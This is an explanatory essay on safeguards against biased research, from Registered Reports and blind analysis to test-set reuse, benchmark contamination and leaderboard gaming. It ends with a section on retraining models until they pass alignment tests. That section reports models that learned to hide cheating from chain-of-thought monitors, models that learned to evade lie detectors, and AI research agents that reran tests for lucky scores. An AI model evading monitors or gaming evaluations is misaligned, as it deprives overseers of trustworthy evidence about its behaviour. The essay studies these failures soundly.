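Researchers who preregister a study still gain from a significant result, and usually nobody checks whether they kept to the plan. The psychologist Christopher Chambers helped introduce Registered Reports at the journal *Cortex* in 2013 to deal with both problems. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes how the format works at the nearly 300 journals that had adopted it by then.

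Journals review Registered Reports in two stages. At Stage 1, before collecting data, the authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can ask for changes, which are more useful at this point than after the money is spent. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. At Stage 2, the authors submit the finished article, and reviewers check only whether the authors followed the plan and whether the data justify the conclusions. The authors can add unplanned analyses if they label them as such.

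Because the journal decides at Stage 1, it can't select articles by their results. The author also loses most of her reason to p-hack, since a null result will be published too, and the Stage 2 check makes p-hacking harder. She may still prefer a positive result. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found that articles with more positive findings were cited more, and this held for Registered Reports too.

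A journal can stop selecting on results without requiring a plan in advance. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) notes that reviewers could judge a finished study with the results removed. At least 13 journals offered this results-blind review by 2022. It protects against publication bias, but the author has already seen her data and could have p-hacked before submitting. Comparing these articles with Registered Reports would show how much each incentive matters, but none of the evaluations below does so.

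### Far fewer positive results

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. In the matched comparison by van den Akker's team, preregistration alone had made almost no difference to the share of positive results.

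The 96% rate is implausible. Even if all those hypotheses had been true, studies with 80% power would have confirmed only 80% of them. A rate of 44% is easier to believe, because honest researchers running studies with 80% power would get it if about half their hypotheses were true, although other combinations would also fit.

Authors may choose the format for studies they expect to fail, such as replications of doubtful findings, but replications can't account for most of the gap. Obels, Lakens and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Open Data and Computational Reproducibility in Registered Reports in Psychology*, examined 62 Registered Reports from 2014 to 2018, and about half of them reported replications. Suppose the same was true of the 71. If the replications succeeded 36% of the time, as they did for the Open Science Collaboration, the original studies must have succeeded about 52%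 of the time to give 44% overall. With SCORE's success rate of 49%, the figure for original studies would be 39%. Even if every replication had failed, the original studies would have reached only 88%.

Chambers and Tzavella raise two explanations that are harder to dismiss. Authors who know that the journal will publish a null result may test riskier ideas, and the format may attract people who were already careful.

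Closer matching makes the comparison a little fairer. O'Mahony notes that Scheel and colleagues found their ordinary articles by searching for a phrase about testing hypotheses, and didn't match them to the Registered Reports by journal or topic. She paired each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, as similar as possible in topic and design. Among articles that stated hypotheses, the results fully supported an average of 35% of the hypotheses in Registered Reports and 62% in ordinary articles. Including partial support, the figures are 46% and 78%.

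The gap remains, but it is about 30 points instead of 52. O'Mahony counted every hypothesis rather than just the first, which may explain some of the difference. Journals that offer Registered Reports may also be more willing to publish null results in general. She also found that hypotheses were no clearer in Registered Reports than in other papers, even though reviewers had gone through the plans.

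Neither comparison rules out the possibility that Registered Reports test riskier hypotheses, but one from parapsychology nearly does. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, examined the early prototype of the format, which the European Journal of Parapsychology ran alongside ordinary articles from 1976 to 1993. If psychic powers don't exist, every hypothesis in both groups was false, so neither group's hypotheses could have been riskier. In the Registered Reports, 11 of 131 tests (8.4%) were significant, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the ordinary articles. Chance would produce about seven and 12, respectively.

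The two coders worked from copies without the page that revealed each article's format, so they couldn't easily have biased the count. Wiseman and colleagues also found no sign that the gap came from the type of psychic ability tested or from methods improving over the years. But as far as they know, the journal didn't keep the original plans, so nobody can check whether researchers followed them. More careful experimenters may also have chosen to submit early.

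### Are they better studies?

A null result is useful only if the study was done well. In *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (Center for Open Science, 2021), Courtney Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to rate 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison articles on 19 criteria. The raters judged the question and methods before they read the results. On average, they rated the Registered Reports higher on all 19 criteria, substantially so for rigour and overall quality but only slightly for novelty.

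About half of the comparison articles had the same lead author as the Registered Report. This is the best available answer to the concern that the format merely attracts careful researchers, although researchers might also save their best studies for it.

The ratings were less blind than the team intended. O'Mahony points out that most raters correctly guessed which articles were Registered Reports, so their opinion of the format could have influenced their scores. Chambers and Tzavella reply that the advantage also appeared among raters who called themselves sceptical or neutral about the format. That answers part of the objection, but Chambers and the Center for Open Science have both promoted Registered Reports for years, so a test by people with less of a stake in the format would be welcome.

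Obels and colleagues tested whether someone else could use the data and code from a Registered Report to get the same numbers. Of the 62 reports they examined, 36 came with both data and code, and the team reproduced the main results of 21, which is 58% of those 36 and 34% of all 62. Most failures had mundane causes, such as missing code or scripts that stopped with an error.

Chambers and Tzavella compare this success rate with 31% in an earlier study of ordinary articles. The comparison is shaky because the checkers in the earlier study wrote their own analysis code, which is harder than running the authors' scripts. The difference in sharing is more impressive. Even after the journal *Cognition* made data sharing compulsory, only 10% of its articles supplied analysis code, compared with 60% of these Registered Reports. But some of the journals that publish Registered Reports required or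 strongly encouraged sharing, so the format itself may not explain the difference.

It is also unclear how closely researchers follow their plans. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, researchers can make only minor changes to a Registered Report's plan, and only with the editor's approval. But The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that when Peter Clayson and colleagues checked 92 published brain-wave studies, only 15 had followed their plans completely. That count mixes Registered Reports with ordinary preregistrations, so we can't tell how much better the Registered Reports did. Many journals haven't required researchers to make the accepted plan public, so outsiders have to trust reviewers to catch any departures from it.

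### No randomised trial yet

In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues judge the evidence mixed for preregistration alone and consistently favourable for Registered Reports. They disclose that the society they wrote for receives sponsorship from two organisations involved in running these schemes. Their reading is fair, but researchers chose the format themselves in all of these studies, so the consistent results don't rule out self-selection as an explanation.

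A randomised trial could test whether Registered Reports work better. Nosek (2022) outlined one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*. The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* describes a set of trials at individual journals, but they test a narrower policy, which applies the same idea to extra work requested by reviewers. The project is still recruiting journals. Randomised evidence is scarce for all these reforms. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a review of 105 studies, found five randomised experiments. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of Registered Reports in psychology presented in June 2026, still described the evidence as limited.

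### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Some remedies let the researcher see data before she commits to an analysis. In blind analysis, she works on real data with the result hidden. In a drug trial, for example, a colleague might shuffle the treatment labels so that each patient's record says "drug" or "placebo" at random. The researcher then decides how to handle outliers and missing answers. When she has finished, the colleague restores the true labels and she runs the analysis once.

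Renaming the groups A and B would protect less well than shuffling the labels, because she could still search for an analysis in which A and B differ. With shuffled labels, she knows that any difference she finds is noise. Physicists often get the same protection by adding a secret number to a measurement, so nobody can tell whether a correction moves the result towards the expected value.

Blind analysis suits the problem that Gelman and Loken described because it allows choices that depend on the data but not on the result. A researcher who finds that a fifth of her participants skipped a question can deal with it sensibly, whereas a preregistered plan might not have covered it.

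Alexandra Sarafoglou, Suzanne Hoogeveen and E.J. Wagenmakers compared analysis blinding with preregistration in 2023, when 120 teams analysed the same data on religion and well-being. Sixty-one teams preregistered their analysis and 59 developed it on altered data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often and took about as long. This is good evidence that people can stick to a plan made on blinded data, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure whether they get fewer false positives.

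Stronger evidence comes from a related step, the assessment of patients. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 medical trials in which some assessors knew who had received the treatment and others didn't. For outcomes that called for judgement, the assessors who knew exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's benefit, by 36% on average. Knowing who received the treatment probably affects data analysis too.

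### Showing every reasonable analysis

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs all the reasonable analyses and reports all the results. Sara Steegen, Gelman and two colleagues introduced the name in 2016. They applied the method to a paper claiming that fertility changed women's religious and political views, one of the papers that defined the fertile days differently from Beall and Tracy. For one of its studies, reasonable choices in preparing the data produced 210 versions of the data set, and the p-values varied widely among them.

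Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed the specification curve, which lines up the estimates from smallest to largest and marks which choices produced each one. Readers can then see whether a result depends on, say, one treatment of outliers. They also devised a test of the whole curve. They shuffle the variable of interest to remove any real effect, rerun every analysis, and repeat this many times. If the shuffled data fairly often produce as many significant results as the real data, the real results are weak evidence of an effect. The test accounts for the overlap between analyses, which made the false-positive rate hard to calculate earlier, because the shuffled data go through the same analyses.

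Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson tried specification curve analysis on a well-publicised claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Very few of 1,728 reasonable analyses gave a significant result, and noise could easily have produced that many. The method can also support a finding, as it did when they applied it to an experiment in which employers called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names.

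Someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable, so the researcher's freedom shifts to that choice. A researcher who wants a null result could hide a real effect among dozens of poor analyses. A multiverse also starts from the data set she chose to publish, so it can't reveal unpublished studies or when she stopped collecting data. These examples show that the method can expose a fragile finding, but no one has tested whether journals that required it would publish fewer false findings.

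### Asking someone else to repeat it

Independent replication deals most directly with p-hacking in the original study, because luck doesn't carry over to new data. If there is no effect and the replicators fix their analysis in advance, they have a 2.5% chance of getting a significant result in the original direction. Two replications would both succeed by luck about once in 1,600 times.

SCORE and earlier projects showed that replication has changed what is known, but it has had less effect on what researchers cite. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported in 2021 that only 12% of citations made after a finding failed to replicate mentioned the failure. Replication is also slow and expensive, and by the time it is done, people may have acted on the original result.

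Journals could make replication more routine. Chambers and Tzavella describe a policy under which a journal that publishes a finding also commits to publishing any sound replication of it, whatever the outcome. Only Royal Society Open Science had fully adopted the policy when they wrote.

### Reporting everything tried

Simmons and colleagues originally proposed a less demanding remedy than any of these, which was to require authors to list all measures, experimental conditions and exclusions. In the Beatles experiment, this would have been enough to reveal the selective reporting.

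Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits showed in 2016 what such a rule might reveal. They compared what psychologists had measured with what they published, using the original questionnaires kept by an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers. About 40% of the studies left out some experimental conditions and about 70% left out some outcomes. Reported effects were about twice as large as unreported ones and about three times as likely to be statistically significant. There is a similar pattern in the drug regulator's antidepressant files.

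In both cases, an outsider held the records. A journal that only asks authors to sign a statement depends on their honesty and on their records, which in Bem's case were patchy. There seems to be no experiment on whether signing one changes what researchers do.

### The remedies side by side

The last column of this table rates the evidence that each remedy reduces or exposes misleading results. A remedy with little evidence may still work.

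| Remedy | What it binds | Who enforces it | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration without an analysis plan | The public record that a study exists | Registries, some journals, the law for many drug trials | Positive heart trials fell from 57% to 8%, but economists' results near the threshold barely changed | Weak and conflicting |
| Preregistration with an analysis plan | Hypotheses and analysis | Usually nobody | Fewer results just past the threshold in economics, no clear drop in positive results in psychology | Mixed |
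| Registry that reviews plans | Hypotheses and analysis, with no later changes | Registry staff | 16% of hypotheses supported in parapsychology, compared with 46.6% | Suggestive, from one small field |
| Registered Report | The author's plan and the journal's decision | Editors and reviewers | 44% positive compared with 96% (Scheel and colleagues); 35% compared with 62% after matching (O’Mahony) | Fairly strong, but not randomised |
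| Results-blind review | The journal's decision | Editors | No direct comparison | None |
| Blind analysis | Choices made before the labels are restored | Whoever holds the labels | Fewer departures from the plan in an experiment with 120 teams | Good for keeping to plans, untested for false positives |
| Multiverse or specification curve | Which analyses readers see | Reviewers, if anyone | Reanalyses that separated fragile findings from solid ones | Good case by case, untested as a policy |
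| Independent replication | Nothing in the original study | Other researchers | 36% of psychology replications significant (Open Science Collaboration), about half in SCORE | Strong for finding errors, weak for correcting beliefs |
| Mandatory disclosure | What authors must report | Journals, or a regulator with its own records | Unreported outcomes were weaker; regulators' files held many hidden failures | Strong where an outsider holds the records, otherwise untested |

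## Does repeated testing distort results in machine learning?

Machine-learning researchers build a small replication into almost every study by holding back some of their data. They usually split the data into three sets. To build a program that recognises animals in photographs, for example, a researcher first trains it on the training set. She then compares versions of the program on the validation set, for instance to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as how fast the program learns. Finally, she measures the best version's accuracy on the test set.

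If she does this once, she can trust the score, because the test photographs had no influence on the program. If the program's true accuracy is 80% and she tests it on 10,000 photographs, the score will almost always be within one percentage point of 80%.

Suppose a researcher is disappointed by her program's score on a test set of 10,000 photographs, so she changes the program, tests it again, and keeps whatever raises the score. Some of her changes will help with photographs in general. Others will only happen to suit those 10,000, which is called overfitting, and she can't tell from the score which changes are which. After enough rounds, she is using the test set as a second validation set and has no separate data left for a final test.

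### How fast a test set wears out

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) worked out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* how many questions, such as "How accurate is this model?", a researcher can ask of one data set before the answers become unreliable. They presented this as the same problem scientists call p-hacking or researcher degrees of freedom. An answer's error is the difference between the answer from the data set and the true answer.

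If the researcher fixes all k questions before seeing any answers, and the test set has n items, her largest error grows roughly as

√(log k / n)

If each question can depend on the earlier answers, it can grow as

√(k / n)

With 10,000 test items, the first formula gives an error of about 2 percentage points for 100 questions and about 3 for 1,000. The second gives 10 and about 32. Both formulas leave out constant multipliers, so they are a better guide to how the error grows than to its exact size.

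Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows where the extra error comes from. For example, someone might have to label 10,000 test photographs as cats or dogs without looking at them. She submits 100 lists of random guesses and sees each list's score, most of which are very close to 50%. She discards the lists that scored below 50% and has the rest vote on each photograph. Each remaining list is right slightly more often than wrong, and the vote adds up these slight advantages.

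Her final list should score about 52.3% if she starts with 100 random lists, and about 57% if she starts with 1,000. Submitting the highest-scoring random list instead would get her 51.3% with 100 lists and 51.6% with 1,000. On new photographs, all of these lists would score about 50%. Only the final list depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to inflate the result this much.

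A researcher can also distort test results by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records. Each record had 10,000 random variables and a random label. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training set and, as a check, kept only those that also did so in the test set. She then combined the best 500 into one model. Its accuracy on the test set was over 63%, although no model could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. Because she had already used the test set to choose the variables, testing the model on it could no longer show that the correlations were due to chance.

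### Making a test set last longer

The standard solution is to use fresh data for every question. But a researcher who divides 10,000 test items among 100 questions has only 100 items for each, so her scores will often be off by several percentage points.

The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed, instead limits what she learns from each test. (A holdout is another name for a test set.) She can do anything she likes with the training set, but she can reach the holdout only through a program that works as follows:

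1. She submits a model, and the program calculates its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, the program gives her the training figure. It adds a little random noise to the threshold, so she can't work out exactly where it lies.
3. If they differ by more, the program gives her the holdout figure with some noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
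4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

If a model scores 92% in training and 90% on the holdout, she sees 92% and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the model has memorised its training data and scores 99% in training but 85% on the holdout, she sees a number close to 85% and loses one unit. The technique of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing any one person's record. If no single test item has much effect on the answers, she can't tailor her model to particular items.

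The simulated analyst no longer overfitted when using this program on the random data, and also found a good model when the team planted 20 variables that predicted the label. The experiment shows that the method can work in practice, but the team used less strict settings than its mathematical proof requires, so the proof doesn't guarantee these results.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions such as those on the website Kaggle, where teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It has fewer steps:

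1. A team submits its predictions, and the organiser calculates their error rate on the test set.
2. If this beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new error rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, the leaderboard shows the previous best again.

Suppose a team's best error rate is 20% and the margin is one point. If its next submission has an error rate of 19.5%, the leaderboard still shows 20%. If the one after that gets 18.7%, the leaderboard shows 19%, and the team now has to get below 18% to change the score again. This defeats the attack with random lists, because most lists don't beat the record and the team learns almost nothing from them.

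The Ladder's error bound grows roughly as the cube root of (log k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. With 10,000 test items and 100 submissions, the bound is about 8 points, hardly better than the 10 points for ordinary scoring. With 10,000 submissions, it is still only about 10 points, while the bound for ordinary scoring rises to 100. The Ladder's guarantee covers only a team's best score, and it weakens if the team cheats by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

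When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the ranking barely changed because the teams had hardly overfitted. They suggest that competitors often behave like the Ladder without meaning to. If people use a test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best, they ignore most of the information that would let them overfit. However, Dwork and colleagues report that Kaggle's final tests on unused data frequently reveal significant overfitting.

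### A decade of reusing the same pictures

By 2019, researchers had been competing for almost ten years on ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images. They often tuned their models on the same images they used to report their results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the effect by building new test sets. They took images from the original sources, gave the people who checked the labels the original instructions, and ran a wide range of old and new models on the new sets.

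Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop was equal to about five years of progress. The models stayed in nearly the same order, however, even though the drop looks like a replication failure. AlexNet, an early model, scored 56.5% on the old ImageNet images and 44.0% on the new ones, while the best model scored 82.9% and 72.2%. The best model's lead over AlexNet grew slightly, from 26.4 points to 28.2. If researchers had gained that lead by overfitting to the old images, it should have shrunk.

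Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. When they built another version of the test set from the images that the most checkers had agreed on, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original. They acknowledge that reuse might have inflated all the scores by about the same amount, which their comparison of models couldn't detect. A harder test can also spread the models further apart, which could hide some overfitting. But the improvements were real, whereas many of the effects in the psychology replications may not have been.

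One reason is that researchers had much less random variation to exploit. In a psychology experiment with 20 people per group, chance can easily produce a difference that looks important. On a test with 10,000 or more images, chance moves a score by a fraction of a point, while the models improved by tens of points.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which is about AI systems that carry out machine-learning research, reviews several other proposed reasons. One is that a score reveals less about the correct answers when each question has many possible answers. Another, from Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang, is that a model can't contain much information about the test answers if someone can describe it briefly to an expert who knows the field but not the test set. By contrast, describing the list from the random-guessing attack would take thousands of separate answers.

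These explanations have limits. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers benchmarks (shared tests for comparing models) that report several scores, such as one for mathematics and another for coding. With only a few scores, the number of test items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so the test set can stay small. With more scores, it can grow with the square root, so four times as many submissions require about twice as many items. This faster growth can begin when the number of scores is only about the logarithm of the number of submissions. Many benchmarks for language models report scores on a range of subjects.

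### When the model has already seen the test

The ImageNet result doesn't address contamination, which happens when test questions get into a language model's training data. The model can then answer them from memory. Much of the training data comes from the internet, where people post test questions and answers. Contamination can invalidate a test even if the developer has never used it before, and a larger test set doesn't help if its questions are in the training data too.

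*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination in 20 benchmarks. Some base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for these questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking, although ranking had been the most reliable part of the ImageNet results.

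A developer can also inflate a score without using any of the test questions. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) lists overtraining on the tested tasks as the other main source of exaggerated results. A model trained on thousands of puzzles of one type may do well on new puzzles of that type without being any better at reasoning in general.

Choosing among prompts creates a more familiar bias. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the instructions for a language model on the same 200 questions. If every version has a true accuracy of 70% and their chance errors are independent, the best will score about 76%. If the developer reports only that score, readers won't know about the other 19 attempts. In practice, the exaggeration is smaller because the versions tend to get the same questions right. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this exaggeration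 the winner's curse and recommends estimating how well the whole search procedure, with a given budget of attempts, performs on new questions.

### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score much like a chess rating. Because visitors keep asking new questions, developers can't simply train a model to memorise the answers.

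In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers anonymously tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before choosing which to release. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. They found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. They argued that if a developer can test privately and publish only the best score, that score will be inflated.

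To measure the benefit of submitting several versions of a model, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. In their simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above a single submission, although their summary of the findings gives about 100 points for 10 versions.

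LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. They also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and said the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. In their own simulation, 50 private tests with 3,000 votes produced a gain of about 11 points, which would fade as new votes came in.

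The two sides were partly measuring different things. For the best of 20 versions to score 50 points above their average, the scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. The operators' figure implies about 5, but it covers only luck in the voting, while Singh and colleagues also allowed for real differences in quality between versions. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a separate note on the simulation, the operators argue that those differences are not a problem because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model.

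This answer works well for real differences, but luck still matters. The identical copies each had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the luckiest of 27 such copies would score about 20 points above their average. New votes would eventually correct this, but the developer might already have announced its rank. The operators promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, they would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

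New votes can't correct the ranking of a model that has improved only at winning votes on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from the site. As the share of this data in training rose from none to 70%, the models' win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Chatbot Arena's operators replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The concern is still reasonable, because a developer who chooses among 27 versions based on votes will favour whatever the voters like.

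Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The researchers wanted the operators to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first reply did not address the point he found most interesting, that developers could choose their best score and leave the others unpublished.

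### Forty-four ways to get a better score

Private testing is one of many ways to exaggerate a model's performance. A 2024 catalogue describes 44 questionable practices in machine learning, most of which are forms of contamination, cherry-picking or misreporting. Cherry-picking is much like p-hacking. Misreporting includes leaving out error bars and claiming that a model can reason because it did well on one narrow test.

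Some of the practices have close equivalents in psychology. A researcher can train the same model from many random starting points and report the best result, much as a psychologist might try several outcome measures. She can also drop the parts of a benchmark where her model does badly, or leave failed studies unpublished. Other practices are more specific to machine learning, such as spending weeks tuning her own method and an afternoon tuning the rival method. The comparison is then unfair, even though both scores are real.

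The catalogue also includes "whack-a-mole", which means watching for particular failures and training the model until each one goes away. The developer in the bookkeeping example did something close to this when she retrained her model until it passed.

The catalogue marks most forms of contamination as plausibly accidental, since developers often train on more text than anyone could read. It also lists the way the field publishes its work as a cause of the problem. Researchers usually have to evaluate their own methods and show that they beat the competition, and companies want good scores for their marketing.

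The catalogue describes practices that can distort results, with examples where its compilers could find them. It doesn't show how common these practices are or how much they raise scores, and the compilers say they aren't claiming that most reported performance is spurious. Measuring this would require records of the tests that developers ran but didn't report, like the drug regulator's files on antidepressants. LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, has such records for its own site but publishes results only for publicly available models.

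## What does a passed alignment test show after repeated retraining?

The developer in the bookkeeping example trained five models before one passed. How strongly the pass suggests that the model is aligned depends on what she did between attempts. She might have scrapped each failed model and started again with an unrelated recipe, trained the model specifically to pass, or rerun the same test on the same model until it passed. The odds that the model is aligned differ greatly among these cases, and a reader who hears only about the pass can't tell which one happened.

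We can compare them using one set of invented numbers, taken from a 2025 argument by the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott. Suppose 10% of the developer's recipes produce an aligned model, and 90% of aligned models pass her test, as do 10% of misaligned ones. Nobody knows the real base rate, and real models don't divide neatly into aligned and misaligned.

### Scrapping every failure

Suppose the developer has 1,000 recipes, of which 100 produce aligned models and 900 produce misaligned ones. Ninety models from each group pass the test, so half of the models that pass are aligned. If she picks recipes at random, tests each model once and stops at the first pass, the model she ends up with has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test.

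A developer who scrapped 30 models before one passed can be as confident in that pass as one who succeeded on the first attempt. Only 18% of models pass, so a developer will need five or six attempts on average, but each failure is evidence against a model she has discarded. P-hacking differs because the repeated tests all concern the same hypothesis. If a researcher tries 20 analyses and 19 fail, those failures are evidence against the claim she reports.

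A pass is equally good evidence whether or not she persists, but her persistence increases the risk to everyone else because she is certain to get a pass eventually. If she tested one model and gave up when it failed, she would have a 9% chance of releasing a misaligned model and an 82% chance of releasing nothing. If she keeps going until a model passes, her chance of releasing a misaligned model is 50%.

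### Training against the test

The odds may be much worse if she uses the test in training, by penalising the model whenever it fails. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get around, so that for any misaligned model that fails, there is a misaligned model with slightly different weights that passes. Training would turn the first model into the second, so nearly every model would pass, and only 10% of them would be aligned.

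He compares this to looking for someone who speaks French. If you stop strangers in the street and ask them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if you put up a poster offering a million pounds for the translation, the first person to walk past will look it up.

MacDermott admits that this part of his argument isn't a mathematical result, because nobody can be sure how the penalty will change the path of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 review, reports mixed results from experiments. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) In one experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating on coding tasks, and it learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning.

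In another study, the research group FAR trained models against lie detectors. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when the training method kept the models close to an honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time. So MacDermott's 10% applies to a test that is easy to fool, and a better test can make a model more honest even when the developer trains on it.

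Critics also doubt that developers can separate training from testing as cleanly as he does. Developers already train models on signals that resemble alignment tests, such as ratings of how honest or harmless an answer looks. One critic argues that what matters is the combined effect on two quantities, which Bayes' rule puts in one line:

odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test

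In the first example, the odds that a model was aligned were 1 to 9 before the test, and aligned models were nine times as likely to pass, so the odds after a pass were even. If training makes every model pass, the test multiplies the odds by 1, so a pass is no evidence of alignment. But if the same training also makes models more honest and raises the share of aligned ones from 10% to 60%, a model that passes has a 60% chance of being aligned. That is higher than the 50% chance we get by discarding the models that fail instead of retraining them.

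The critic suggests this could happen if a developer uses the test early, while the model is too weak to fake its answers, and so shapes its values before they become fixed. The critic also points out that an organisation might scrap several training runs at $10 billion each, but would eventually run out of patience and money.

MacDermott said he was not convinced. The critic's algebra is correct, but in practice a developer who trains against her only test can't tell whether the share of aligned models rose to 60% or stayed at 10%, because all her models pass in both cases.

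### Testing the same model again

The true counterpart of p-hacking is simpler than either of these. The developer trains one model, gives it the test up to k times, and reports only the pass. Suppose the errors are independent, so a misaligned model has a fresh 10% chance of passing each time. Its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.9^k, which is the earlier formula for false positives with a threshold of .10. An aligned model will almost always get through. If the developer reports a pass, the probability that the model is aligned is

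0.1 × (1 − 0.1^k) / [0.1 × (1 − 0.1^k) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.9^k)]

This gives 50% for one try, 37% for up to two, 21% for up to five and 15% for up to ten. With unlimited tries it falls to 10%, because every model passes eventually.

The developer misleads people by hiding the failures. If a model fails four times and then passes, someone who sees all five results can work out that the odds are more than 6,500 to 1 against the model being aligned, since an aligned model would hardly ever fail four times in a row. If the developer reports only the pass, a reader who assumes it was the only test will think the model is as likely to be aligned as not.

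This kind of retesting is most misleading when errors are independent from one test to the next. Language models usually give somewhat different answers each time, so luck plays a part in whether they pass. But a misaligned model that fails for a stable reason will keep failing, so retesting it would waste money without misleading anyone.

AI research agents have already tried to get better scores by repeating a test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to make smaller models behave better. They checked 1,601 of the agents' attempts for cheating and confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A lucky rerun reached the top three on one leaderboard, but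 none of the 39 cases was among the methods the team reported.

### Repairing a failed model

Correcting a failed model falls between retesting it and replacing it. The repairs in the bookkeeping example might have changed the model's goals, or only its behavior in the test.

Suppose half of her repairs amount to a new recipe, each with the usual 10% chance of producing an aligned model. The other half leave the model's goals unchanged and only give it another independent try at the test. If she keeps repairing the model until it passes, the final model has a 37% chance of being aligned. If only one repair in five amounts to a new recipe, the chance is 23%.

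A well-informed repair can be more likely to work than a fresh start. The developer might read the transcripts, correctly work out why the model hid its mistakes, and find a recipe that works 40% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability that it had worked to 86%.

If she tries to repair the model by adding training examples that look like the test, a misaligned model's chance of passing may rise far above the 10% of a plain retest while its goals stay the same. This does by hand what the penalty did automatically. She may not know whether her repair changed the model's goals or only its test behavior, and an outsider who knows only that she "made improvements" can't tell.

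### When nobody knows how many recipes work

So far we have assumed that the developer knows 10% of her recipes work. A commenter on MacDermott's argument objected that recipes are likely to succeed or fail together. Many of the field's ideas will work if alignment turns out to be easy, and almost none will if it turns out to be hard. Recipes also tend to come from the same people, with the same blind spots.

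To see how much this matters, suppose it is equally likely that half of all recipes work or that none do. The test is the same as before, and the developer honestly scraps every failure. Imagine 10,000 developers in each case.

On the first attempt, 5,000 developers in the first world pass, and 4,500 of their models are aligned. In the second world, 1,000 developers pass, all with misaligned models. Of the 6,000 models that pass, 4,500 are aligned, so a model that passes on the first attempt has a 75% probability of being aligned.

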